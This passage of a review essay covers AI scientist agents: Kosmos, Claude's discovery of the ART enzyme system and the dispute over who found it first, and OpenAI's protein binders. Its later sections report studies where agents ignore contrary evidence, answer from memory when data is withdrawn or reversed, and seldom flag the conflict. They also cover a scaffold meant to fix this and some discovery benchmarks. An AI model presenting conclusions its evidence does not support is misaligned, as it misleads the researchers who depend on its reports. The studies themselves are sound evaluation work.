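The overall figure of 79.4 per cent is a poor guide to whether Kosmos makes discoveries, because a discovery usually depends on the interpretation. A report might correctly state that two chemicals rose and that an earlier paper linked them to a certain pathway, but still be wrong about what the pathway is doing. The figure for interpretations is based on only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent.

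One of the runs used data from mice. Researchers had activated brain cells that lower body temperature and found that the cooling protected the animals' brains from injury. They gave Kosmos their measurements of brain chemicals, which were unpublished at the time, and asked which changes might explain the protection. Kosmos concluded that the brain was recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, instead of making them from scratch. The researchers had also pointed to recycling.

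The two analyses agreed almost perfectly on how much the top 15 chemicals had changed, with an $R^2$ of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. Because both used the same measurements, this mainly shows that Kosmos did the calculation correctly. Its explanation is less secure. Kosmos ruled out new production because levels of the finished nucleotides didn't rise and fall with those of their raw materials. But each group had only five or six mice, and one measurement per animal can't show how fast a pathway is running. Mitchener and colleagues accept that the data can't settle this point.

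The Kosmos paper presents seven discoveries, including some outside biology. Three reproduce findings that people had already made, two add support for existing discoveries, and one is a new method of analysis. The paper describes the remaining one, about how neurons age, as a discovery that human researchers had not made before. An expert in the field checked each of the seven with a separate analysis. These checks are useful, but some of the people involved were close to the project. For example, the first author of the mouse study is also an author of the Kosmos paper.

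The academic groups who worked with Kosmos estimated that a 20-cycle run did about six months of their own work. The developers calculated 4.1 months, assuming that a person needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do each analysis. Their figure measures how much work Kosmos did, but a good scientist might have reached the same conclusions after reading far fewer than 1,500 papers.

### Claude and the CRISPR-like repeats

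Robin and Kosmos each started from a specific question about a disease or a dataset. In 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude agents the broader task of finding new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) says the agents found one with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

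*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. The agents ran on Claude Mythos 5 and worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and did each task, another reviewed the work, and the agents could add tasks as they went. They searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters, found about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to review.

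During a side investigation, an agent was reading the DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme when it noted that a repeating pattern was visible "by eye". Before reporting it, the agent counted the copies, looked for similar arrangements in known systems, and checked published papers. The enzyme comes from phages, and its gene sits beside a partner gene and 3 to 21 copies of a unit about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The evenly spaced repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, but ART lacks the *cas* genes found near CRISPR repeats.

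In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that an ordinary search program would have missed the pattern because it finds only the features its programmers specify. A human expert can notice something odd, but can't read billions of sequences. If the agents can do both, they could be valuable even when no single observation requires much insight.

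There is good evidence that the repeats exist and do something. Anthropic's scientists found that cells copy the array into a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8 per cent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs. Anthropic still described ART's function as unknown when it updated its announcement on 28 October. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that ART might turn out to be a new way to edit genes, but nobody has yet shown that it edits anything.

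### Who found the repeats first?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already found these systems. He told Martínez Ron (2026), in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, that he had described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Rodríguez Mestre calls Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) adds that his private Claude account held drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems.

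Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he can't prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more human direction and existing knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. According to Recul, however, Anthropic says its staff only wrote the opening prompt and did the laboratory work afterwards, and that the agents themselves decided which candidates were worth pursuing.

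Both sides could be right about novelty. Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, and a careful literature search would not have found Mestre's unpublished work, so ART could be new to the published record even if he already knew about it. Anthropic's claim is also fairly narrow, because earlier studies had identified the enzyme and the company says only that Claude appears to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner protein. If Mestre's files show both, he noticed them first, but outsiders can't judge this until they can compare the files with Anthropic's results.

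It is harder to decide how much of the discovery was Claude's own. The agents may have found the repeats independently, but in principle people could have steered the search, or information from Mestre's files could have reached the model, though nobody has shown that it did. The session records show an agent noticing the repeats in the DNA. This is real evidence for independent discovery, but the records, like Aletheia's logs, can't show everything the model learned in training. Two groups studying the same family of enzymes could easily come across the same conspicuous pattern, so the match with Mestre's work isn't a remarkable coincidence.

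Mestre's argument about human direction is stronger. People chose the enzyme family and the database, and Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He described the agents as good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts". But choosing an enzyme family is much less specific than pointing to one stretch of phage DNA. On the available evidence, it seems fair to credit people with the question and the laboratory work, and Claude with noticing the repeats.

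An outside auditor could settle more of this if Mestre provided dated drafts and Anthropic let the auditor search Claude's training data for passages from them. Anthropic could also repeat the search that led to the discovery, using a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded his work. When Co-Scientist matched José Penadés's unpublished results on phage tails, people took it as a sign of the system's ability. A similar match causes suspicion here because Mestre's results were already in an account with Anthropic, the company that made the discovery.

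### OpenAI's protein binders

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a result on protein binders that was much easier to check. A binder is a small protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target, as many modern drugs do. Designing one from scratch used to take months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. In the experiment that article describes, Claude chose where the binders should attach to each target and then ran existing design programs. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the general-purpose model did more of the design itself.

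The researchers gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins. For one of them, IL-7Rα, the model proposed how a designed protein might interact with the target, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support this interaction. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino acid sequences for the designs and selected which ones to test. OpenAI's partner Onava, a protein company, made 322 of the designed proteins and found that 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their targets.

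oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists at least one success for every target: 18 for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. The TrkA success is the least secure. If the test wrongly detected binding in 1 per cent of the proteins that didn't bind, about three of the 35 successes would be false.

Measuring binding is a good way to test a designed protein because the result doesn't depend on the model's predictions, and another laboratory can make the same protein and repeat the test. OpenAI also reported how many designs failed in the laboratory, so readers can judge the method by its success rate rather than by a few good examples. But this rate applies only to designs that the specialised models had selected, and it would probably have been lower without that selection.

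The specialised models also make it difficult to tell how much GPT-6.2 contributed. A protein's amino acid sequence determines whether it will fold into the intended shape, so a program that chooses good sequences might make some mediocre designs work. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares the 10.9 per cent success rate with the 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. Those figures come from separate experiments, and success depends heavily on the target, so the comparison is only a rough guide. A fairer test would use the same targets for both models and run their shapes through the same sequence and selection programs.

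In a second experiment, GPT-6 models wrote amino acid sequences for proteins whose structures were already known. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Of the 182 new versions, 128 (70 per cent) bound to the target. For fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 redesigned versions (66 per cent) still bound. These rates are much higher than those in the first experiment, but the task was easier because the original proteins already worked.

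OpenAI's strongest result comes from a computer test in which a model must design a protein around a fixed structural feature. An unreleased model succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Nobody has made these designs in a laboratory. OpenAI also warns that the models may have memorised parts of some of the benchmarks.

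To become a drug, a protein that binds its target must also change what the target does, avoid affecting similar proteins, remain stable and be safe. OpenAI has not yet tested any of this. A new binder is closer to an invention than to a scientific discovery. It may help researchers study its target, but making it doesn't explain what the target does in the body or why a disease develops.

### From single successes to a closed loop

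Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where results can be checked relatively quickly. In biomedicine, Zitnik and colleagues accept that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI scientists, but call the closed loop "still often anecdotal".

Robin's first round of experiments showed that one ROCK inhibitor worked, and its second produced a related drug, ripasudil, that seemed to work better. This apparent closed loop is one short sequence for one disease, and there was no comparison to show that the first round's results helped. Robin had ranked a ROCK inhibitor among its top candidates before any experiments, so it might have suggested ripasudil anyway.

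Zitnik and colleagues think that closing the loop will require agents that can follow an investigation for months and tests that extend from the laboratory to the clinic. The agents would also have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy results. A clinical trial, for example, may produce only one result after several years. Noise could mislead an agent even when results arrive quickly. If Robin had used Finch's 7.5-fold figure to plan its next round, it would have given ROCK inhibitors much more weight than the human analysis justified.

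They also want the AI system to keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it. The record would help outsiders see whether an agent revised a hypothesis because of an experiment and work out what people contributed, which is part of the disagreement over ART.

Bisht and colleagues argue that people will continue to do an essential part of the work. They point out that for both Robin and Kosmos, people specified the problem, provided the data and defined success. They attribute this to how developers build these systems, and doubt that larger models alone will change it. The ART search is a partial counterexample, because the agents chose which of thousands of candidates to pursue and followed up something that nobody had told them to look for. But people still set the goal, and they have to do the experiments that could show what ART is for.

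Robin's developers have already used it to generate hypotheses for ten other diseases, which could provide a better test of whether it learns from experiments. Researchers could test a first round of drugs for each disease, then have Robin suggest a second round twice, once with the real results and once with the results shuffled between drugs. If the drugs suggested after the real results worked more often, that would be good evidence that Robin learns from experiments. This test would take many more laboratory tests than the original study, but it would give a success rate across ten diseases instead of one promising drug.

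## Do agents draw their conclusions from the evidence?

Giving Robin shuffled results would show whether its next suggestions depend on the real ones. Researchers can check whether any agent relies on its evidence by reading the record of a run to see what the agent did with each result, or by changing the results to see whether the conclusion changes too. In 2026, two groups each tried one of these methods, and both found that agents often reach conclusions that don't depend on the evidence they have.

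### Mapping an agent's reasoning

For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, published in April 2026, Martiño Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains and read the records of the runs. In four domains, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope, the agent mostly had to carry out a known procedure correctly. Three others required it to form and test hypotheses: working out a molecule's structure from its spectra (the problem DENDRAL worked on), identifying the ions in a solution, and inferring a hidden network of resistors. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell somewhere in between.

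They combined three base models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B) with two simple scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its next action in one stream of text. In the other scaffold, it calls tools through a structured interface. The agents were better at following procedures than at working with hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ReAct scored 100 per cent on building catalyst surfaces. On identifying ions, it scored 60 per cent when there were only a few candidates and 28 per cent when there were 15 or more.

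To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments to an answer. In a second pass, the model linked steps wherever the text supported a link. The researchers then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. One run on a molecule's structure went like this:

| What the agent did or saw | Label | Link |
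|---|---|---|
| Suggested a certain isopropyl ester | Hypothesis | |
| Simulated the ester's spectrum | Test | Produced the evidence below |
| Six hydrogens in the simulated signal, three in the measured one | Evidence | Informed the judgment below |
| Concluded that the molecule wasn't the ester | Judgment | Contradicted the hypothesis |
| Submitted the ester anyway, because simulations can be wrong | Commitment | No link to a revised hypothesis |

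In another run, the agent asked for a list of possible structures and received 20, including the correct one. It never used the list and guessed structures one at a time. In the diagram, no link leads out of this evidence, which is how the researchers identified evidence as ignored.

### How often agents ignored evidence

| Pattern | Share of runs containing it |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the agent never used | 68% |
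| A hypothesis that it never tested | 53% |
| No belief revised at any point | 71% |
| A belief revised after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68 per cent figure is the share of runs in which an agent ignored some evidence, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Overlooking one result out of thirty counts the same as ignoring all thirty. Claude, the most successful of the three models, called more tools and so had more results to overlook, which probably explains why it ignored some evidence in 81 per cent of its runs, compared with only 35 per cent for GPT-OSS. Claude also revised a belief after contrary evidence in 41 per cent of its runs, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for GPT-OSS.

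The 68 per cent figure also combines all kinds of task. The rate was 82 per cent on procedural tasks, where some results may need no interpretation, and 60 per cent on tasks where agents had to test hypotheses.

The labels warrant caution. They cover only ReAct runs, apparently 626 of them. Three experts reviewed 25 of these and agreed with 95.7 per cent of the model's labels and links. But this review seems to have checked whether the links in the diagram were correct, not whether any were missing, and ignored evidence appears as a missing link. The model had instructions to leave out a link if it was uncertain. It also read each run in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it could miss a link when the agent used evidence much later. The true rate of ignored evidence may therefore be lower than reported. Some of the detailed figures also conflict. The appendix puts Claude's rate of revision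 after contrary evidence at 4 per cent in the text and 41 per cent in a table, and only the table fits the headline result.

The base models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle evidence better. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), models classified invented proteins from a series of measurements. Models that answered without first reasoning broke Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. Modern reasoning models applied it correctly and could use code to approximate answers that have no exact formula. But the models started with a complete list of hypotheses, and because the proteins were invented, they had no prior knowledge that could conflict with the measurements.

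### Base model or scaffold?

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated how much the base model and the scaffold each affected success. They used separate questions to measure each model's knowledge and reasoning in each domain, then fitted a statistical model that predicted success from these abilities, the task, the scaffold and the level of detail in the tool instructions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance, the domain and difficulty of the task for 30.1 per cent, and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent.

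Explained variance is the part of the differences in success that the statistical model can account for. How it divides between the base model and the scaffold depends on which ones the researchers chose to compare. If they test three base models of very different ability but two similar scaffolds, the base model will look more important than the scaffold.

The scaffold also had some large effects that the 1.5 per cent does not reflect. On building surfaces, GPT-OSS scored 100 per cent with structured tool calling and zero with ReAct, while Claude scored 100 per cent with both. On one version of the ion problem, Claude scored 46 per cent with ReAct and 22 per cent with structured tool calling. The statistical model assumed that a scaffold has the same effect on every base model, so opposite effects could partly cancel out. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which covers medical agents, counts the interaction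 between scaffold and base model separately. Some of GPT-OSS's trouble was probably with formatting rather than reasoning, since 41 per cent of its runs contained malformed responses.

Other comparisons have found much larger differences between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent with one scaffold and 34 per cent with another. The gap may shrink as models improve. In the coding results compiled in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent depending on the scaffold, while the later Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73.2 and 77.6 per cent. On scientific workflows, *SciWorkBench* (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor Codex was consistently the better scaffold across four base models.

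ReAct may also be a poor choice for judging what agents can do. It performed worst of the four scaffolds for all three models in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), although that test used only 15 retail tasks. The base model usually seems to matter more than the scaffold, but the 1.5 per cent figure applies only to the two scaffolds that Ríos-García and colleagues compared.

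### Changing the evidence

Kate Zhang and Yuante Li changed the evidence instead. Their study, *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, on 18 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with measurements of gene activity in individual cells from a published study.

For every question, they prepared three more versions of the data. The first shuffled and renamed entries without affecting the evidence, the second removed the evidence for the correct answer, and the third reversed that evidence so that it supported a different answer. They checked every version with a statistic chosen in advance. They also cleaned the files, because an agent in an early test had detected a swap from a file name left in the compressed data.

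They then calculated evidence-grounded accuracy, or EGA:

$$\text{EGA} = \Pr\big[a(E) = c^* \ \text{and}\ \big(a(E_w) \ne a(E)\ \text{or flag}(E_w)\big)\ \text{and}\ a(E_r) = c'\big]$$

Here $a$ is the agent's answer, and $E$, $E_w$ and $E_r$ are the original, withdrawn and reversed data. The correct answer is $c^*$, and the reversed data support $c'$. An agent gets credit only if it answers correctly from the original data, either changes its answer or says the data can't settle the question when the evidence is withdrawn, and gives $c'$ when the evidence is reversed.

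One question asked which of four genes "was used to identify endothelial cells" (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence by deleting PECAM1 from the data, and reversed it by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell. The 16 runs fell into three groups:

| Runs | Original data | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Grounded? |
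|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, flagged as unsupported | PAX7 | Yes |
| 2 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 | No |
| 11 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | No |

Accuracy on this question was 100 per cent, but evidence-grounded accuracy was 3 out of 16, or 19 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that PECAM1 was missing and still chose it as "the only option left". That choice is fairly sensible if an agent has to pick something, and ruling out the other three genes does use the data. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents chose it in 57 per cent of the runs where evidence had been withdrawn and in none of the runs with the original data.

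Across all 18 questions, the results were:

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 35% |
| Biomni with Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | Not tested | 39% |

The three Claude models in Claude Code averaged 95 per cent accuracy with the data and 83 per cent without it. Their evidence-grounded accuracy averaged 41 per cent. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61 per cent of runs. Chance variation can't explain much of this, because shuffling the data without affecting the evidence left the answer unchanged 98 per cent of the time.

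Haiku's lead is less impressive than it looks because part of it came from runs where Haiku changed its answer after the evidence disappeared but didn't report that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of the measure that requires such a report, every agent scored between 17 and 28 per cent.

### Why one run can't show grounding

Zhang and Li also prove that nobody can establish evidence grounding from a single run, however detailed the record. Suppose one agent compares the four genes and always reports the one most specific to endothelial cells. A second agent does the same comparison but answers PECAM1 even when the result is a different gene. On the original data, where the result is PECAM1, both agents run the same code, write the same text and give the same answer. Any score calculated from that run must therefore be the same for both, although only the first agent would change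 its answer if the evidence were reversed. A second agent of this kind can be constructed for any run.

This argument rules out certainty, but a record can still provide some evidence. If an agent visibly ignores its results, there is good reason to doubt its conclusion, so the labelling by Ríos-García and colleagues remains useful. The argument also applies to Zhang and Li's own method, because an agent could respond correctly to both of their changes and still fail to respond to a third.

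### Prior knowledge against data

An agent might fail to follow reversed evidence because it can't analyse the data, or because it relies on prior knowledge instead. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in both the data and the text of ten questions with meaningless codes.

| Claude agents, ten questions | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
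| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Hiding the gene names barely affected the agents' accuracy with the data, so their knowledge of the genes had probably been overriding an analysis they could do.

An agent should sometimes trust its prior knowledge over the data it is given. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that PECAM1 and PAX7 really have exchanged roles in this tissue, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone mixed up the two columns. Either would produce the swapped data, so a mix-up is ten times as likely, and a good biologist would stick with PECAM1. The question also asks which marker "was used", which is partly about the original study rather than the data. EGA counts such an answer as ungrounded even when it is sensible.

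This defence covers only some of the runs. A biologist who overruled the data should report the conflict, but most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned one. The agents were also only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. They followed these 67 per cent of the time.

The agents did give a useful warning when asked how well the data supported their answers. After a reversal, they claimed full support in only 13 per cent of the runs where they kept the original answer, compared with 84 per cent of the runs where they followed the evidence. People who use these agents could routinely ask this question, which takes almost no effort.

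The set of questions is small because Zhang and Li built and checked every version by hand. Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions could each be decided by a single statistic, and for four of those the original data didn't support the official answer. The estimates are therefore rough, and the 95 per cent interval for how often Opus 5.5 followed reversed evidence runs from 39 to 80 per cent.

Zhang and Li also used four problems with synthetic genetic data, where the agents had little to recall. Agents could follow the evidence in these problems and still be wrong. When Zhang and Li swapped the patients and the controls in one problem, Opus 5.5 changed its estimate from 1.87 to −1.87. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so it responded perfectly to the swap but failed the problem both times.

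### EpiCompass

Yu and colleagues tried to fix such failures with a scaffold. EpiCompass, which they released in November 2026, is the system mentioned earlier for tracking unexplored directions, but it also tracks hypotheses, evidence and beliefs. They began by sorting the failures of a ReAct agent into four types:

- **Grounding errors:** the agent's own data don't support its claim, for instance because it misread or invented a result.
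- **Exploration errors:** it considers too narrow a range of hypotheses.
- **Cognitive errors:** it recognises conflicting evidence but doesn't revise its belief.
- **Implementation errors:** the idea is sound, but the code or formula is wrong.

EpiCompass stores the investigation as a tree, in which each new hypothesis sits below the one it builds on. It works as follows:

1. When the agent wants to propose a hypothesis, the base model generates four candidates. It picks one that fits the results so far and opens a promising new direction.
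2. After each new hypothesis or experiment, the scaffold runs every hypothesis on every result, and marks each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral.
3. The base model reads these marks and gives each hypothesis a probability, so that they add up to 1.
4. The agent receives a summary of the leading hypotheses, the conflicts, any results that nothing explains, and any inputs it has never varied.
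5. When the agent first submits an answer, it sees the whole tree, and can revise the answer, experiment further or confirm it.

Suppose the agent is investigating an altered law of gravity and measures a force of 8 at distance 1 and a force of 1 at distance 4. An inverse-square law that fits the first result predicts 0.5 for the second, so EpiCompass marks a conflict. If the agent then proposes an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2, both results fit. The summary would still show that the agent had never changed the masses.

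Yu and colleagues tested EpiCompass on three hidden-law benchmarks, which are simulated worlds whose rules the agent has to work out through experiments. The table compares it with ReAct. The first two result columns give accuracy, and the last gives the error in predicting how particles move, so lower is better in that column.

| Base model | NewtonBench | ActiveSciBench-Chem | DiscoverPhysics (error) |
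|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6% → 60.9% | 64.2% → 79.0% | 25.46 → 1.42 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7% → 53.0% | 87.7% → 90.1% | 0.121 → 0.012 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% → 72.1% | 69.1% → 85.2% | 117.8 → 0.376 |

EpiCompass also beat an adapted version of POPPER on all these measures. But some of the gains are less useful than they look. An agent that always predicted the average position would have an error of about 1, so the law was still worse than that baseline after its error fell from 25.46 to 1.42. Better predictions also didn't always come with better explanations. On DiscoverPhysics, where a language model graded the agents' explanations, the grades rose with two of the base models but fell slightly with Gemini-3.7-Flash.

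### Can a scaffold repair reasoning?

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that "scaffold engineering alone cannot repair" the failures they found, and that developers will have to train base models to reason better. They compared the two scaffolds and also gave agents part of an earlier successful run to continue. The first step or two was enough to raise the success rate in predicting material properties. On tasks involving spectra, ions and synthesis planning, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run.

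This is weak evidence against scaffolds in general. EpiCompass makes an agent check its own conclusions later, which handing it someone else's first steps doesn't do. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they left out more advanced scaffolds and that their scores show only what minimal ones achieve, but the conclusion in their abstract goes further.

EpiCompass contradicts the strongest version of their claim, because it reduced two of the relevant kinds of error without changing the base model. In 243 runs on NewtonBench with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, grounding errors fell from 25.1 to 19.8 per cent and cognitive errors from 15.7 to 9.5 per cent. Most of the errors remained, so these results don't rule out a weaker version of the claim. The base model also made a large difference. With ReAct, NewtonBench scores varied by 28.8 points between base models, while EpiCompass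 added 5.6 to 15.3 points.

It isn't clear that EpiCompass makes the base model reason any better, because the scaffold itself checks each hypothesis against each result instead of leaving this to the model. This works well when a hypothesis is a formula that a program can run, but it would be much harder to apply to a claim about why a disease develops. Other scaffolds also make agents write down and revise their beliefs, including *EvoSCM* (2026), which uses causal models, and the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol of Takahara and Mizoguchi.

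Nobody has settled the disagreement directly, because the two groups used different tasks, base models and definitions of error. A fairer test would run EpiCompass in the eight domains and label the results the same way.

### Does the process matter if the answer is right?

If a verifier can check the answer, how the agent reached it matters much less. A proof that Lean accepts is valid even if the agent ignored half of its notes. An experiment can likewise confirm a hypothesis that began as a guess.

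How an agent reaches its answer matters more when its analysis is the main reason to believe that answer. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that if an agent gets the right answer while ignoring contrary evidence, nobody knows how reliable it will be on new problems. The experiment with hidden gene names supports this, because recall helped little once the agents couldn't recognise the genes.

Their evidence about reliability is less persuasive. On the spectra and ion problems, an agent had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on every one of four to six attempts. But an agent that is right half the time has only a 3 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row, even if its reasoning is sound. A better test of whether ignoring evidence does harm would be to compare runs of the same model on the same problem and see whether those that ignored evidence failed more often.

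### How do human scientists compare?

Neither study tested people on the same tasks, so we don't know how many human scientists would do better. A chemist's notebook probably contains many measurements that led nowhere, which would also count as ignored evidence. Many biologists would answer the PECAM1 question without opening the file. In the immigration research described earlier, human teams with opposing views disagreed even more than the agents did.

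Ríos-García and colleagues point out that peer review, replication and the risk to their reputations help keep human scientists careful. Agents face none of this unless people arrange it, and using one agent to check another may not be enough. In one of Zhang and Li's tests, on tooth decay, agents built on Claude Code, Codex and Biomni all noticed that the samples they needed were missing, then all gave the same answer from memory.

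## Can a benchmark measure discovery?

A benchmark can measure several of the abilities that discovery requires, but scoring whether a result is new and important is much harder. Recall also complicates measurement, because an agent that remembers an answer may not have been able to find it on its own. Testers can prevent recall by inventing a world with its own laws or by using unpublished research. They can also let agents choose which results to pursue and have reviewers judge the papers.

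### Worlds with altered laws

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, took 12 real laws of physics and changed their exponents or operations. They made one or two changes to get an easy version, then added more for the medium and hard versions. One series for gravity goes like this:

| Version | Law |
|---|---|
| Real | $F = G\,m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| Easy | $F = G'\,m_1m_2/r^{1.5}$ |
| Medium | $F = G'\,(m_1m_2)^2/r^{1.5}$ |
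| Hard | $F = G'\,(m_1+m_2)^2/r^{1.5}$ |

The constant $G'$ has different units from $G$, so that the units on both sides of the equation still match. Each law has nine altered versions, and each version appears once by itself and twice inside a larger system, which makes 324 tasks. In one task about the speed of sound, the agent can measure only how long an echo takes to return from a wall, and has to calculate the speed from that. It gets up to ten rounds of experiments, with at most 20 measurements in each.

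Recalling known laws doesn't help with these tasks. Three models that had to guess the laws without any data scored zero, even after a hint that the laws were altered. On an older benchmark that only rearranged real equations, GPT-4.1 got 35 per cent right without data.

Zheng and colleagues describe two attempts by GPT-4.1 at the easy version of gravity. In one, the model could run experiments but not code. It first took 20 measurements across a huge range of masses and distances, then fixed both masses at 2 and repeatedly doubled the distance. The force was 3.337 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 4 and 1.180 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 8, so it fell by a factor of 2.83, compared with 4 under the real law. Since $2^{1.5}$ is 2.83, these two measurements suggested the correct exponent of 1.5, but the model submitted the real inverse-square law.

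In the other attempt, GPT-4.1 could also run Python:

1. It measured the force for ten combinations of masses and distances.
2. It compared the results with the inverse-square law. Some matched, but others were too large by factors such as 1.41 and 31.62.
3. It collected more data and wrote a program to try 71 exponents between 0.5 and 4. The best fit was 1.5.
4. It submitted $F = 6.674 \times 10^{-5}\,m_1m_2/r^{1.5}$, which was correct.

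The search succeeded partly because it tried exponents 0.05 apart, and 1.5 was one of them. Some of the hard laws in the benchmark use the number $e$, about 2.718, as an exponent. For those, the search would have found 2.70, which the benchmark counts as wrong. Its judge, a language model, ignores the constant at the front of a law but requires the exact exponents.

Access to code raised GPT-4.1's average score from 5.8 to 18.9 per cent, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50.6 to 40.9. In one task about heat, Gemini worked out an exponent of 2.5 by hand when it had no code. With code, it tested a series of whole-number exponents, ran out of turns and submitted the textbook law. Zheng and colleagues suspect that code led the stronger models to stop exploring too early, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

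### Hidden particles and enzymes

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 22 simulated worlds that are less like textbook exercises. Some contain invisible particles, and in others the forces change over time. The agent proposes experiments, sees how particles move, and submits both a program that predicts their motion and an explanation in words. In May 2026, the strongest of eleven models passed only half of the worlds and consistently failed those that required it to infer something hidden.

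*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveSciBench-Chem, a benchmark of 57 tasks about the speed of enzyme reactions. The agent can vary seven conditions, including temperature, acidity and the concentration of an inhibitor, and has to find out which ones matter and how. Unlike NewtonBench, it tests whether an agent can choose the relevant variables.

The benchmark may not stay difficult for long. In May, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored zero on the enzyme tasks by itself, but reached 50.9 per cent for numerical accuracy with a scaffold that chose experiments on which the candidate laws disagreed. By November, Yu and colleagues had got 87.7 per cent from Gemini-3.7-Flash with the simple ReAct scaffold. The comparison is rough, because Yu and colleagues seem, from their percentages, to have used only some of the tasks.

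The other two benchmarks were still hard. The table gives the November results with EpiCompass, along with GPT-5's result from 2025 with neither EpiCompass nor code:

| Base model | NewtonBench, easiest setting | NewtonBench, hardest setting | DiscoverPhysics, passed on one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 92.6% | 11.1% | 3.0% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 90.7% | 17.6% | 15.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94.4% | 16.7% | 3.0% |
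| GPT-5 (2025) | 90.3% | 40.3% | – |

Yu and colleagues used only small or fast models, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. The ranking of the models also depends on the benchmark, which a single score for "discovery ability" would hide. With ReAct, Gemini-3.7-Flash was the worst of the three models on NewtonBench and the best on ActiveSciBench-Chem.

### What should count as finding the law?

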